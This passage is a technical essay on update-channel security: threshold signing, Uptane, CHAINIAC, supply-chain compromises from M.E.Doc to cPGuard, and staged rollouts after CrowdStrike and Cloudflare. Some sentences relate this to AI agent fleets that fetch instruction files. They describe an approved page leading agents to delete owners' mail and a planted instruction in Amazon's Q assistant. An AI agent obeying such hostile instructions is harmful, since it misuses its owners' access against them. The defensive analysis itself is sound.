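Adding keys without raising the signature threshold increases the danger of theft, because a thief can use any one of them. HTTPS has this weakness, because a client accepts a certificate from any authority it trusts. Samuel and colleagues suggest that a small project could have two keys for each of its root and targets roles and require signatures from both. This protects well against theft but nearly doubles the chance of being unable to sign. The root role can replace a lost targets key, but if too many root keys are lost, it cannot replace them.

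All these figures assume independent thefts. If one team keeps all its keys on one office network, a single intruder may take them together. The beta-factor model gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose half of each key's 5% risk comes from events that expose every key, and the other half comes from separate thefts:

- a shared event exposes all three keys: 2.5%
- no shared event, but separate thefts take at least two: 0.975 × (3 × 0.025² × 0.975 + 0.025³) = about 0.18%
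- total: about 2.7%

The two-of-three system is now less than twice as safe as a single key. Moving to three of five would lower the risk only to about 2.5%, because extra keys don't protect against the shared event. If all of the risk were shared, it would stay at 5% however many keys the team had.

Nobody has good figures for how often thieves steal signing keys, and Samuel and colleagues say the probability is hard to determine. They still conclude that keys stored together provide only as much security as one key. They advise keeping the keys on separate systems under different passwords. They also recommend creating them with different software, since a flaw in one program could make all the keys it created easy to guess.

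### Uptane: updates for cars

A car contains many small computers that control parts such as the engine and the door locks. These computers run software from several suppliers, typically lack a reliable clock, and in some cases have little memory. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) adapted TUF to these conditions.

Uptane adds a role called the director. When a car checks for updates, it sends its identification number, and the director looks up which computers the car contains. The director then signs a list, specific to that car, of the exact file each computer should install. This lets a carmaker withdraw a faulty version at once, but it requires the director's key to stay online. The carmaker and its suppliers separately sign every file that cars may install, using the targets role and its offline keys.

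The more capable computers accept a file only if its hash appears in both the director's list and the targets file. An intruder who takes over the director can then choose among files that the carmaker or its suppliers have signed, but cannot add a new one. This could still cause harm, because two genuine files may not work together. Computers with less memory check only the director's list, so they will install whatever an intruder sends if the intruder controls both the director and the car's main updating computer. Kuppusamy and colleagues therefore recommend checking both the list and the targets file for any part that affects safety.

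A computer without a reliable clock cannot check whether a file has expired, so Uptane adds a time server. Each computer sends the server a random number, and the server signs that number together with the current time. An attacker cannot reuse an old reply, because its random number would not match the one the computer just sent.

Each computer in the car also signs a report of what it has installed, and the car sends these reports to the director, so the carmaker can see when only some of the computers have installed an update. An operator withdrawing a bad instruction from a fleet of agents would need similar reports, because server logs show which agents downloaded a correction but not which ones applied it. The police had the same trouble counting the computers that their file had cleaned of Emotet.

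By 2023 Uptane had become a standard under the Linux Foundation. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, who used formal methods to verify its security properties, write that it is widely considered the next de facto standard for updating cars over the air.

### CHAINIAC: witnesses and a public log

TUF's checks offer little protection if the keyholders sign a special version of an update for a few users. A government might force them to, or a thief with enough keys might do it. The server could send the special version to those users and the ordinary one to everyone else, and each client would find valid signatures and current dates.

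*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) makes a release aimed at one person visible to others. Enough of the developers must first approve and sign each release. Independent servers called witnesses then check those signatures, and some of them rebuild the program from its source code to confirm that it matches the version on offer. If enough witnesses agree, they sign the release together and add it to a public log. Clients accept only releases that the witnesses have signed, so anyone sending a special version to one person must also publish it where everyone can examine it.

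Dishonest witnesses might try to keep two logs and show them to different people. The threshold prevents this as long as fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest. With four witnesses, at most one of them dishonest, each log entry needs three signatures. Two conflicting entries would need six signatures from four witnesses, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those two is honest and would refuse.

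Rebuilding takes most of the effort. Nikitin and colleagues report that compiling the Tor Browser takes 32 hours on a modern laptop, so they gave the work to witnesses instead of users. In their prototype, a witness spent about five minutes on an average package. They simulated up to 127 witnesses but measured rebuilding on only four and extrapolated. Checking the whole Debian collection of about 52,000 packages added 16% to a client's download.

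Of 127 rebuilt Debian packages, 20 produced a hash different from the published one. A strict witness would have refused to sign those releases even if nobody had tampered with them. Instruction files avoid this problem because the agent receives the same text that reviewers read. A public log for such files would need only the text, its signatures and its place in the sequence.

A log helps only if someone reads it, and by then the targeted users may already have installed the release. But it leaves evidence that the publisher cannot quietly remove, and Nikitin and colleagues argue that attackers who prefer secrecy would be less inclined to attack. The same year, *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) applied a similar idea to APT, the package manager that Debian and Ubuntu use. Its system can detect backdoors aimed at particular users and identify the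 maintainer responsible for a package, without giving maintainers extra work.

### The limit of approval

A signature shows who approved an update and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the update is safe. Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's own procedures for managing its code are secure, and Uptane's design relies on other methods to handle break-ins at the systems that build the software. Since 2017 attackers have exploited this gap by getting malicious releases signed with vendors' own keys.

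More signers can help catch a bad update only if each one examines the change. If two people sign because a colleague asked them to, the threshold still protects against a stolen key, but only one person has reviewed the update. Nikitin and colleagues concede that even honest, competent developers will miss some bugs and some carefully disguised backdoors. Reviewers of an instruction file or a signed skill must also predict how a language model will respond to the text.

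The TUF specification applies to a single text file just as it does to a program, so an operator could use every check described here on an agent's instruction page. The agents would then accept only a page that the operator had approved, and would notice if someone kept them from getting a newer one. But TUF doesn't check what the page says, so if the operator approved a page containing a sentence that led agents to delete their owners' mail, the agents would still accept it.

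## Trusted update channels taken over by attackers, 2017 to 2026

Between 2017 and 2026, attackers repeatedly delivered malware through vendors' own update systems. Security companies call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker breaks into a supplier to reach its customers. The victims had often followed standard security advice by installing updates promptly from the genuine source. Attackers can get in at several points between the programmer and the customer, and a defence at one point may not protect another.

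### M.E.Doc and NotPetya, 2017

Ukrainian companies use the accounting program M.E.Doc to deal with the tax authorities. In 2017 about 80% of the country's businesses had it, according to *The MeDoc Connection*, a report by Cisco Talos, the security company that investigated the attack on M.E.Doc's servers. Attackers had added a backdoor, hidden code that let them run commands on a customer's computer, to the updates of April 14, May 15 and June 22. The backdoor contacted M.E.Doc's own update address every two minutes, so its traffic went to a server that customers already trusted.

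On June 27 the attacker logged in with an administrator's stolen credentials and set the update server to forward its traffic to another machine. That machine sent out NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their files. New infections began at about 9:12 UTC and stopped at 12:31, when the attacker restored the original settings. Ukrainian police confirmed that NotPetya had affected more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine, and it also hit multinationals that did business there.

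The attacker didn't need a signing key that day because customers had already installed the backdoor in an ordinary update, and it ran any commands the server returned. Signing only the updates would not have covered those commands.

The first altered update went out 74 days before the attack. In the first days after the attack, M.E.Doc's makers denied several times that anyone had broken in, according to SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Operators Accessed M.E.Doc Server Using Stolen Credentials*. The company later gave investigators access to the server, and Ukrainian police seized its machines to prevent further attacks.

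### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Attackers got into the company's build system, which turns source code into the finished program, and altered Orion there. SecurityWeek reported from the company's findings that they did not modify the stored source code, so a programmer who reviewed it would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered program with its own key, as it did every release.

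SolarWinds customers received the compromised updates between March and June 2020. The Update Framework could not have exposed the compromise, because the authorized signer had signed the same file that customers received. The suspected Russian hackers went unnoticed for almost nine months, according to iTnews' *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised*.

On December 13, 2020, SolarWinds alerted about 33,000 Orion customers. *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020) quotes a filing in which the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it believed fewer than 18,000 of them had installed an altered version of Orion. In 2021, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers and complained that reporters had mistaken the larger figure for the number of victims. The US government counted roughly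 100 companies and nine federal agencies among the targets.

Some of the gap came from customers the attackers could not reach. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* explains that many had downloaded the update without installing it, and others ran Orion on networks with no internet connection. The attackers chose not to pursue most of the rest.

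### Notepad++, 2025

Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows, popular with programmers. In June 2025 attackers gained control of a server at the company that hosted its website. When certain users' updaters looked up the download address for the latest version, the attackers sent them to a different server, which supplied malware. The attackers did not alter the program or its source code.

CERT-Renater, the security team of France's research network, reprinted the maintainer's statements in *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), which includes the hosting company's account. According to the company, routine maintenance on September 2 cut off the attackers' access to the server. But they still had passwords for the company's internal services and could have kept redirecting traffic until the company changed them, which it finished doing by December 2.

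The attack worked because the updater did not properly check what it downloaded. The file containing the download address was unsigned, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise*. A version released in December 2025 began rejecting installers without a valid signature. ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats* (2026) describes a February 2026 version that also checks the address file's signature.

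Nobody knows how many people received the malware. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) reports attacks between July and October 2025 on about a dozen machines belonging to a government body in the Philippines, a financial organization in El Salvador, an IT company in Vietnam and a few individuals. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that Google also saw affected organizations in South Korea and France. Each security company sees mainly its own customers, so the full list is probably longer. The maintainer first warned users on December 9, about six months after the attack began.

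### AOMEI and cPGuard, 2026

AOMEI Backupper, a backup program for Windows, regularly polls its maker's servers for promotional pop-ups. A configuration file gives the address and hash of the package to download. The program did not authenticate this file (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026, *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*). An attacker who changed the address could therefore change the hash to match.

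From April to July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered AOMEI's configuration files and restored the originals five to ten minutes later, so anyone who inspected the server between attacks would have found genuine files. Mandiant's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) calls this the first supply-chain attack its investigators had encountered with such short tampering windows.

ManageEngine, the security company where Santharam and colleagues work, detected the malware at two customers on May 28 and warned AOMEI in June. AOMEI at first blamed someone tampering with the update in transit, according to ManageEngine, and the attackers struck at least twice more. Martin and Greig (2026) report in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* that AOMEI found traces of the intrusion only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of one attack. Google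 identified victims in almost a dozen countries but expects there were more.

At both Notepad++ and AOMEI, the attackers exploited a small text file that specified what the program would download. Two cases do not establish a trend, but a vendor may easily regard such a file as settings and protect it less carefully than the program. Vendors could make the same mistake with an agent's instruction file, even though it has more influence over what the software does.

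In November 2026, an attacker took over the update channel of cPGuard, a security program for web hosting servers. Zorz (2026) reports in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* that the attacker uploaded fake updates to the vendor's storage within five minutes. In just over 70 minutes, about 2,950 customers' servers installed one and ran it with full administrator rights. The fake update collected password hashes, keys and other sensitive data.

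The attacker had a key for uploading files to storage, and the vendor, OPSSHIELD, has not established how they got it. The key alone was evidently enough to take over the update channel, unless the attacker could also produce whatever signature customers' servers checked. The operation took about ten hours from the first probe. OPSSHIELD attributed this speed to attackers' use of AI tools, though speed alone doesn't show that this attacker used any.

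OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) reports that the attack was detected within 12 hours. Its sample log entries show fake updates installed as much as ten hours apart, which is hard to reconcile with a spread lasting little more than 70 minutes. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports the company's first estimate that the attacker had retrieved 32 files of stolen data, each from a different customer server. That estimate included only confirmed thefts.

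### Reach and harm

An attack's reach is the number of installations that receive the altered update. Its harm depends on what the attackers do to those installations and what the owners lose.

| Case | What the attackers controlled | Did a signature check stop it? | Reach | Known victims | Time from start to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc | Vendor's update server | No, the backdoor ran the server's commands | Potentially 80% of Ukrainian businesses | More than 2,000 companies in Ukraine | 74 days |
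| SolarWinds | Build system | No, the vendor's signature was valid | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers | Almost nine months |
| Notepad++ | Server at the hosting company | No, the updater's checks were too weak | Unknown | About a dozen machines seen by Kaspersky, plus others seen by Google | About six months to the first public warning |
| AOMEI | Configuration files | No, the files were not authenticated | Unknown | Organizations in almost a dozen countries | One to two months |
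| cPGuard | Update storage | No | About 2,950 servers | At least 32 servers, by an early count | Within 12 hours |

The SolarWinds attackers chose their targets after the update had spread to as many as 18,000 customers, and they hacked fewer than 100 of them. Vanderlee and Carrera describe the same pattern in early 2026, after attackers had altered the installers of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program. The malware first collected information about machines in several countries, and the attackers then pursued government and scientific organizations in Belarus and Thailand. The Notepad++ attackers chose their targets before sending anything, so most users who checked for updates during the months-long attack received the genuine program.

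An attack that reaches few targets can still do serious harm. In 2025 North Korean hackers altered a cryptocurrency company's website to target a single customer. They stole an estimated $1.4 billion, according to Vanderlee and Carrera.

But wide reach is dangerous even when the attackers use little of it. Most SolarWinds customers with a working backdoor escaped further attack because the hackers weren't interested in them, and a different group could have attacked them too. M.E.Doc's backdoor reported each company's registration number, which would have let the attackers choose targets one by one. On June 27 they used the same channel to cause destruction across Ukraine. Cisco Talos thought the attackers lost a lot by doing this, since it exposed their access to most of the country's businesses, and suspected that they had other ways into their most important targets.

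An attack through a widely used update channel also creates work for customers whom the attackers ignore. OPSSHIELD told server owners to treat any server that might have run the script as compromised and to replace its passwords and keys, whether or not the attacker had retrieved that server's data.

Selective attackers are harder to catch because they produce fewer suspicious events. Kaspersky's researchers thought the group that attacked Notepad++ limited its targets partly to avoid losing access. The mass attacks on M.E.Doc and cPGuard were noticed within hours, while the selective ones lasted for months.

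Attackers may also be selective because following up on each compromised system takes skilled people's time. The cPGuard script avoided this by collecting data from every server automatically. A hostile instruction to a fleet of AI agents could also avoid it, because each agent would use its own judgment and its owner's access to carry out the instruction. Attackers would then probably harm a larger share of the systems they reached than the SolarWinds attackers did.

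### Checking how a program was made

In the SolarWinds attack, the vendor signed a malicious program without knowing it. One response is the reproducible build, in which a project removes accidental differences, such as the time of compilation, so that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Independent parties can then rebuild the program and compare hashes, as CHAINIAC's witnesses do.

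Comparing hashes from two separate build systems would probably have exposed the altered Orion updates, because the attackers had changed only the original build system and not the stored source code. SolarWinds or a trusted partner would have had to make the comparison, since Orion's source code was not public. The second build system would also have needed different administrators and credentials, just as threshold signing needs separately held keys. Otherwise the attackers could have altered both systems in the same way, and the hashes would have matched.

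Another response is in-toto, a framework for recording who performed each step in making a program. Torres-Arias, Cappos and colleagues presented it in 2019. It works as follows:

1. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, such as writing, testing and compiling, and the keys allowed to sign for each.
2. Whoever performs a step, whether a person or a machine, signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out.
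3. The customer's software checks that an authorized key signed each record and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.

In-toto can detect a file swapped between steps, because the records no longer match, and a file added at the end, because it has no records. But a hijacked build machine can falsify the records of its own work. At SolarWinds, it could have recorded the clean source code as its input and the altered program as its output, and the records would have been consistent. To catch this, the plan would have had to require two independent machines to compile the program and produce the same hash, which combines in-toto with reproducible builds.

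| Case | Would independent rebuilding have caught it? | Would in-toto have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc | The altered updates, if the source code was clean, but not the commands on June 27 | The altered updates, unless the attacker could sign for the build steps, but not the commands on June 27 |
| SolarWinds | Yes, if the second system was independent | Only reliably with two independent builders |
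| Notepad++ | Only if each updater compared its download with the independent result | Yes, if the updater checked the records |
| AOMEI | No, the attackers changed a configuration file, not a build | Yes, if the program required records for configuration files and packages |
| cPGuard | Only if each server compared its download with the independent result | Yes, if each server checked the records and the attacker lacked the signing keys |

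Cisco Talos found that the M.E.Doc attacker had access to much of the company's network, so the attacker might well have obtained the keys for the build steps. A much simpler measure would have been enough in the last three cases. Customers' software could have required every file to have a valid signature made with a key that the attackers did not have. Neither method checks whether the source code is safe. In 2025 an attacker got a harmful instruction into the source code of Amazon's Q extension, a coding assistant, and faithfully rebuilding the extension from that code would have reproduced the instruction.

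### How rare these attacks are

The usual argument for keeping automatic updates despite these cases is that attackers far more often exploit old flaws in software that nobody has updated. Vanderlee and Carrera partly support this argument, writing that attacks on vendors' source code or update systems remain rare, with only "a handful" identified in 2025 and early 2026, mostly for espionage against a limited set of targets. The AOMEI report and the cPGuard attack came after their article.

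Programmers build software from freely available components called open-source packages, which attackers also target. Vanderlee and Carrera cite a count by the Open Source Security Foundation in which reported malicious packages rose 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. Many of these were probably new packages that nobody trusted, but some attackers took over popular ones. In July 2026, the FBI warned that a group called TeamPCP had distributed altered updates for widely used developer and security tools through trusted channels.

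None of these figures directly compares hijacked updates with attacks on unpatched software. The two can also occur together. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. After the M.E.Doc attack, Cisco Talos still advised customers to prioritize patching the computers that ran M.E.Doc. The former host of the Notepad++ website likewise advised the maintainer to turn on automatic updates for the site's software.

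A simple example shows why updating can be the better choice on average and still leave a serious risk. Suppose each of 1,000 machines without updates has a 2% chance a year of falling to an attack on an old flaw. Suppose updates would remove that risk, but bring a 0.2% chance a year that someone takes over the channel and compromises every machine:

- without updates: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 compromised machines a year on average
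- with updates: 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 compromised machines a year on average

Updating reduces the average loss by 90%, but the owner now has a one-in-500 chance each year of losing everything at once. These numbers are invented. Machines without updates would not fail entirely independently of one another either, since a worm like Conficker can hit many of them through one flaw.

Waiting before installing an update can reduce the risk of installing a hijacked one. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend holding new JavaScript packages for at least 24 hours. Since July 2026 Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to programmers, has by default waited three days before proposing a new version. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week, and the registry removed them within three hours. At that rate people download axios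 about 1.8 million times in three hours, though many projects would have stayed on an older version.

A one-day wait would have protected users from the axios attack and, if OPSSHIELD's 12-hour figure is right, from the cPGuard attack too. It would have made no difference in the SolarWinds attack, which took months to discover. Waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, and it works only if someone examines the update in the meantime.

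## Faulty updates that failed everywhere at once, 2007 to 2026

Some of the largest failures of shared update channels involved no attacker. In August 2007, Skype, an internet phone service with more than 220 million users, broke down for two days, and the company blamed a routine update from another company. Later failures at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare came from small configuration files that each company sent to its whole fleet.

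### Skype and synchronized load

Skype attributed the outage to huge numbers of its users' computers restarting within a short time after receiving Windows patches (quoted in Disruptive Telephony's *It's official*, 2007). Skype usually tried to log in as soon as a computer started. Millions of computers therefore tried to log in at roughly the same moment (Fortt, *EBay*, 2007). Skype also relied on its users' machines to run much of its network, so the restarts probably reduced its capacity just as demand rose.

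Some people doubted this account. TechRadar pointed out that Skype failed on Thursday, two days after Microsoft released the patches. Microsoft had also been releasing patches every month since 2003, according to Duebendorfer and Frei's *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), so Skype must have survived many earlier rounds of restarts. In a statement quoted in Memex's *From the Skype blog…*, Skype also blamed a previously unseen bug in how its network allocated resources, which prevented the network from repairing itself as it normally could.

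The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *The Skype Outage* (2007), called it a "self-propagating restart failure" and wrote that such failures had happened before. They begin with synchronized load, demand from many machines that arrives at once because a shared event has lined up their timing. Suppose a service can handle 5,000 logins a second, and a million programs need to log in again:

- all return within one minute: 1,000,000 ÷ 60 = about 16,667 a second
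- each first waits a random time of up to ten minutes: 1,000,000 ÷ 600 = about 1,667 a second

If a million simultaneous requests crash the service and every program retries exactly one minute later, the requests arrive together and crash it again. The failure can continue long after the original cause has passed.

The usual remedy is a random delay, which each program must choose separately. A fixed ten-minute delay would only move the spike by ten minutes. If a million programs chose random delays of up to ten minutes, their requests would arrive slightly unevenly, but almost no second would bring more than about 1,800.

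Programs should also widen the range of possible delays after each failed attempt, because nobody knows beforehand how many will return. If ten million returned, a ten-minute range would still produce 16,667 requests a second. Doubling the range twice, to 40 minutes, would reduce that to about 4,167.

If each agent in a fleet waited a random time of up to 30 minutes before polling, the average wait would be 15 minutes, which would matter only if the agents needed an urgent correction. But the delay would only spread out their fetches, and all of them would still get a faulty file.

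### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of an attack, includes a program called a sensor that runs on each customer's machine. CrowdStrike occasionally releases new versions of the sensor's code and, between them, sends configuration files that list patterns of suspicious behavior to look for. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress that the company released 10 to 12 of these configuration updates a day (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

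In February 2024, CrowdStrike released sensor code that could detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for the new detector, but the code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got through:

1. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, and all of them had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field. The sensor never needed the missing value, so the tests passed.
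2. The first patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, also had a wildcard there and caused no trouble.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The company's validation program approved it because the definitions file listed 21 fields.
4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The code didn't check the length of the list, so it read memory beyond the end, and Windows crashed.

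CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of earlier releases among the company's reasons for releasing the July patterns. But none of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the field worked.

CrowdStrike installed new sensor code on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, before offering it to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration files had neither safeguard and went to every customer "in one session", as Meyers put it. He said the company had not treated them as code because they were "strictly configuration information". A configuration file can still cause a crash, though, depending on how the receiving program handles it.

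CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. The outage disrupted emergency call systems and led airlines to ground flights and hospitals to cancel surgeries. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the failure hit a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and cost $5.4 billion.

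### Why withdrawing the file did not revive the machines

Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were not affected. Those that had crashed often could not download the corrected file. Part of CrowdStrike's sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error stops the whole computer, and this part loads early in startup so that it is running before any malware. An affected computer could therefore restart, read the faulty file again and crash before it had been online long enough to download the corrected one.

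CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired connection because it connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on July 22. About 99% of sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the faulty update, which CrowdStrike had corrected in little more than an hour.

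The bad file stopped machines from polling, so their recovery time can't be calculated by assuming they replaced it at the next poll. The 78 minutes determined how many machines received the file, but how long they stayed broken depended largely on how quickly their owners could repair them.

Some of CrowdStrike's competitors argued that security companies should send such updates to software outside the kernel, where an error would stop only one program. Meyers replied that security software needs kernel access to detect an attacker's attempts to disable it. Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that a faulty update from another security company, Symantec, had crashed its customers' computers in 2007. Symantec responded by removing code from the kernel, releasing updates incrementally and building a way for computers to recover automatically. Automatic recovery would have helped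 most in 2024, because it doesn't require a crashed machine to connect to a network.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. One of its products scores how likely each visit is to come from an automated program. The scoring model uses a file that lists the traits it should consider, called features. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so the model could keep up with new kinds of attack.

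At 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, Cloudflare changed the access permissions on a database that supplied a file of features to its traffic-handling software. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the query that built the file did not specify which of two databases to search, so after the change it returned duplicate entries. The file then exceeded 200 features, the most the software could accept, and the software failed. From about 11:28, visitors to many websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025) lists the social network X and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

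Cloudflare's published figures don't quite match. It says the file doubled in size, but the usual count of about 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.

The engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering. An attack can stop and start, but a faulty release usually leaves a system broken. Cloudflare was gradually changing permissions across its database cluster, and a query ran on the cluster every five minutes to generate a file. The file was bad if the query ran on a part with the new permissions and good otherwise. Each good file restored the network until the next bad one arrived.

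An attack also seemed plausible because Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large traffic floods, and its status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. Eventually every part of the database produced bad files, and the network stayed down. The engineers began investigating at 11:32 but did not focus on restoring an old version of the file until 13:37. They had a good file across the network by 14:30 and restored the last services at 17:06.

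Cloudflare's gradual change to the database did not limit the damage, because the company still sent each finished file to its whole network. If engineers have changed a tenth of a database and each query runs on a part chosen at random, each file has a 10% chance of being bad. The chance that all 12 files built in an hour are good is 0.9¹², or about 28%. An operator who wants to limit the damage has to release the file itself in stages, not just changes to the system that produces it.

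Synchronized load appeared again during the recovery, after Cloudflare had fixed the original fault. Many customers had been unable to log in to the control panel, and their backlog of login attempts, together with retries, slowed it badly from 14:40 until engineers added capacity at about 15:30.

### How staged release works

In a staged release, an operator sends an update to a small share of the fleet, watches for problems, and widens the release only if none appear. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 agents and the operator releases an update to 1%, then 10%, then 100% of them, waiting four hours after each of the first two stages.

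| Time since release | Agents with the update | Delay for agents added at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 hours | 10 | None |
| 4 to 8 hours | 100 | 4 hours for 90 agents |
| After 8 hours | 1,000 | 8 hours for 900 agents |

If a fault shows up within four hours, the operator can stop the release with only 1% of the fleet affected. On this schedule, CrowdStrike's file would probably have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million, since the company withdrew it well within the first four hours. But an urgent fix would reach 90% of the fleet eight hours late. The average delay across all 1,000 agents is (90 × 4 + 900 × 8) ÷ 1,000, or 7.56 hours.

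The first stage also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If an update harms one agent in 200, the chance that a first stage of ten agents shows no harm is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. With the 100 agents in the second stage, the chance is still 61%. A company with millions of machines would easily notice such a fault after updating 1% of its fleet, but a small operator needs larger stages or closer checks of each agent.

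The operator must also watch for incorrect output, not just crashes. Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software that day, and only the newer one returned errors. The older one would have passed a check that counted only crashes, but it gave every visit a score of zero, so websites that blocked automated programs also turned away large numbers of real visitors.

Google used chance instead of fixed groups to control releases of its Chrome browser. According to Duebendorfer and Frei, each copy of Chrome checked for updates every five hours, but Google's servers announced a new version only with a probability that the company set for each release. At a probability of 10%, a tenth of the browsers would receive the update at their first check, about 41% would have it after five checks, and 65% after ten. This limited the load on the servers and the early damage from a fault, and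 the company could raise the probability once it was satisfied with the update.

Holds of several hours don't suit files that change often. At CrowdStrike's pace of 10 to 12 updates a day, an eight-hour release would leave three or four updates in progress at once, and engineers would have to work out which one was responsible if something went wrong. Cloudflare would have produced 48 newer versions of its file during a single four-hour hold. Such files need automatic checks that take seconds, and software that keeps using the last good version when it cannot read a new one. Cloudflare said it would start checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checked files from users.

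A fault that stays dormant can pass through every stage of a rollout. CrowdStrike released the sensor code containing the mismatch in stages in February 2024, and a configuration file triggered the fault 142 days later. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage interrupted email and other workplace services around the world. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Microsoft traced it to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. Longer holds might catch some of these faults, but holding an update for months is impractical.

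### The case for fast updates

Security fixes can arrive much more than eight hours late when users have to act. Using logs from Google's web servers, Duebendorfer and Frei measured how many daily users of four browsers had the latest minor version 21 days after its release. The table gives each browser's best result among its four most recent releases.

| Browser | How it installed updates in 2009 | Users with the latest version after 21 days |
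|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Automatically, without asking | 97% |
| Firefox | After one click from the user | 85% |
| Safari | Through the operating system's update service | 53% |
| Opera | By a manual reinstallation | 24% |

Three weeks after a new release, 3% of Chrome's users still had an old version, compared with 76% of Opera's. Updating Opera took about ten decisions, such as where to install it and whether to accept the license. Some people also told the researchers they avoided updates because updates interrupted work, broke things, or might be impossible to undo.

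The study has limits as evidence for automatic updates. Duebendorfer worked at Google, which makes Chrome. He and Frei measured how many people had the latest version, not how many fell victim to attacks or how often an update failed. Firefox also led Chrome for the first five days, probably because it checked often and pressed users to restart, while Chrome waited for them to restart on their own. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, how many users update in those five days may matter more than how many have updated after three weeks.

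Still, the difference between 97% and 24% is too large to be due to these limits alone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre strongly recommends automatic updates because they close security gaps with little effort, according to *The Hidden Dangers of Outdated Software* (2025).

Publishing a patch also endangers anyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using language models to do this. Justin Cappos, who led the 2008 study of package managers, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI made attacks much easier to launch but was better at exploiting flaws than fixing them. If so, the time users can safely wait before installing a patch is shrinking.

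Five large organizations had outages within a week in November 2026. Microsoft's services failed on November 11. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network halted flights across the United States for more than four hours. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on November 16. On November 17, Apple lost several services after an internal update, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down.

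Nobody has shown that these outages were linked. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a connection or a cyberattack, and the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) repeated that there was no evidence of an attack. Several unrelated failures in one week can look like a single common-cause failure.

Officials did blame hurried patching for at least one of them. In October, security agencies had urged everyone to update PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, after AI helped find serious flaws in it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", including the NSA's. The agency's own statement, in Toropin and Tucker's *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (2026), mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true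 if technicians were installing the patches during planned maintenance, but the NSA gave no further details.

Officials also told a House committee that routine maintenance and patching caused the disruptions (DiMolfetta, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, 2026). That goes further than the published explanations, since JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and did not mention a patch. Former security officials warned more generally that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, 2026).

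Despite these failures, the government did not advise organizations to delay updates. On the day the NSA's network failed, US cyber authorities urged organizations to install a fix for a critical flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. They evidently considered a possible outage less dangerous than leaving the flaw unfixed.

Whether that is the right choice depends on how fast attackers work and how often fixes are faulty. Suppose attackers compromise 0.1% of unpatched machines every hour, and one fix in 100 would break every machine that installs it, visibly and at once. For a fleet of 1,000 machines on the staged schedule above:

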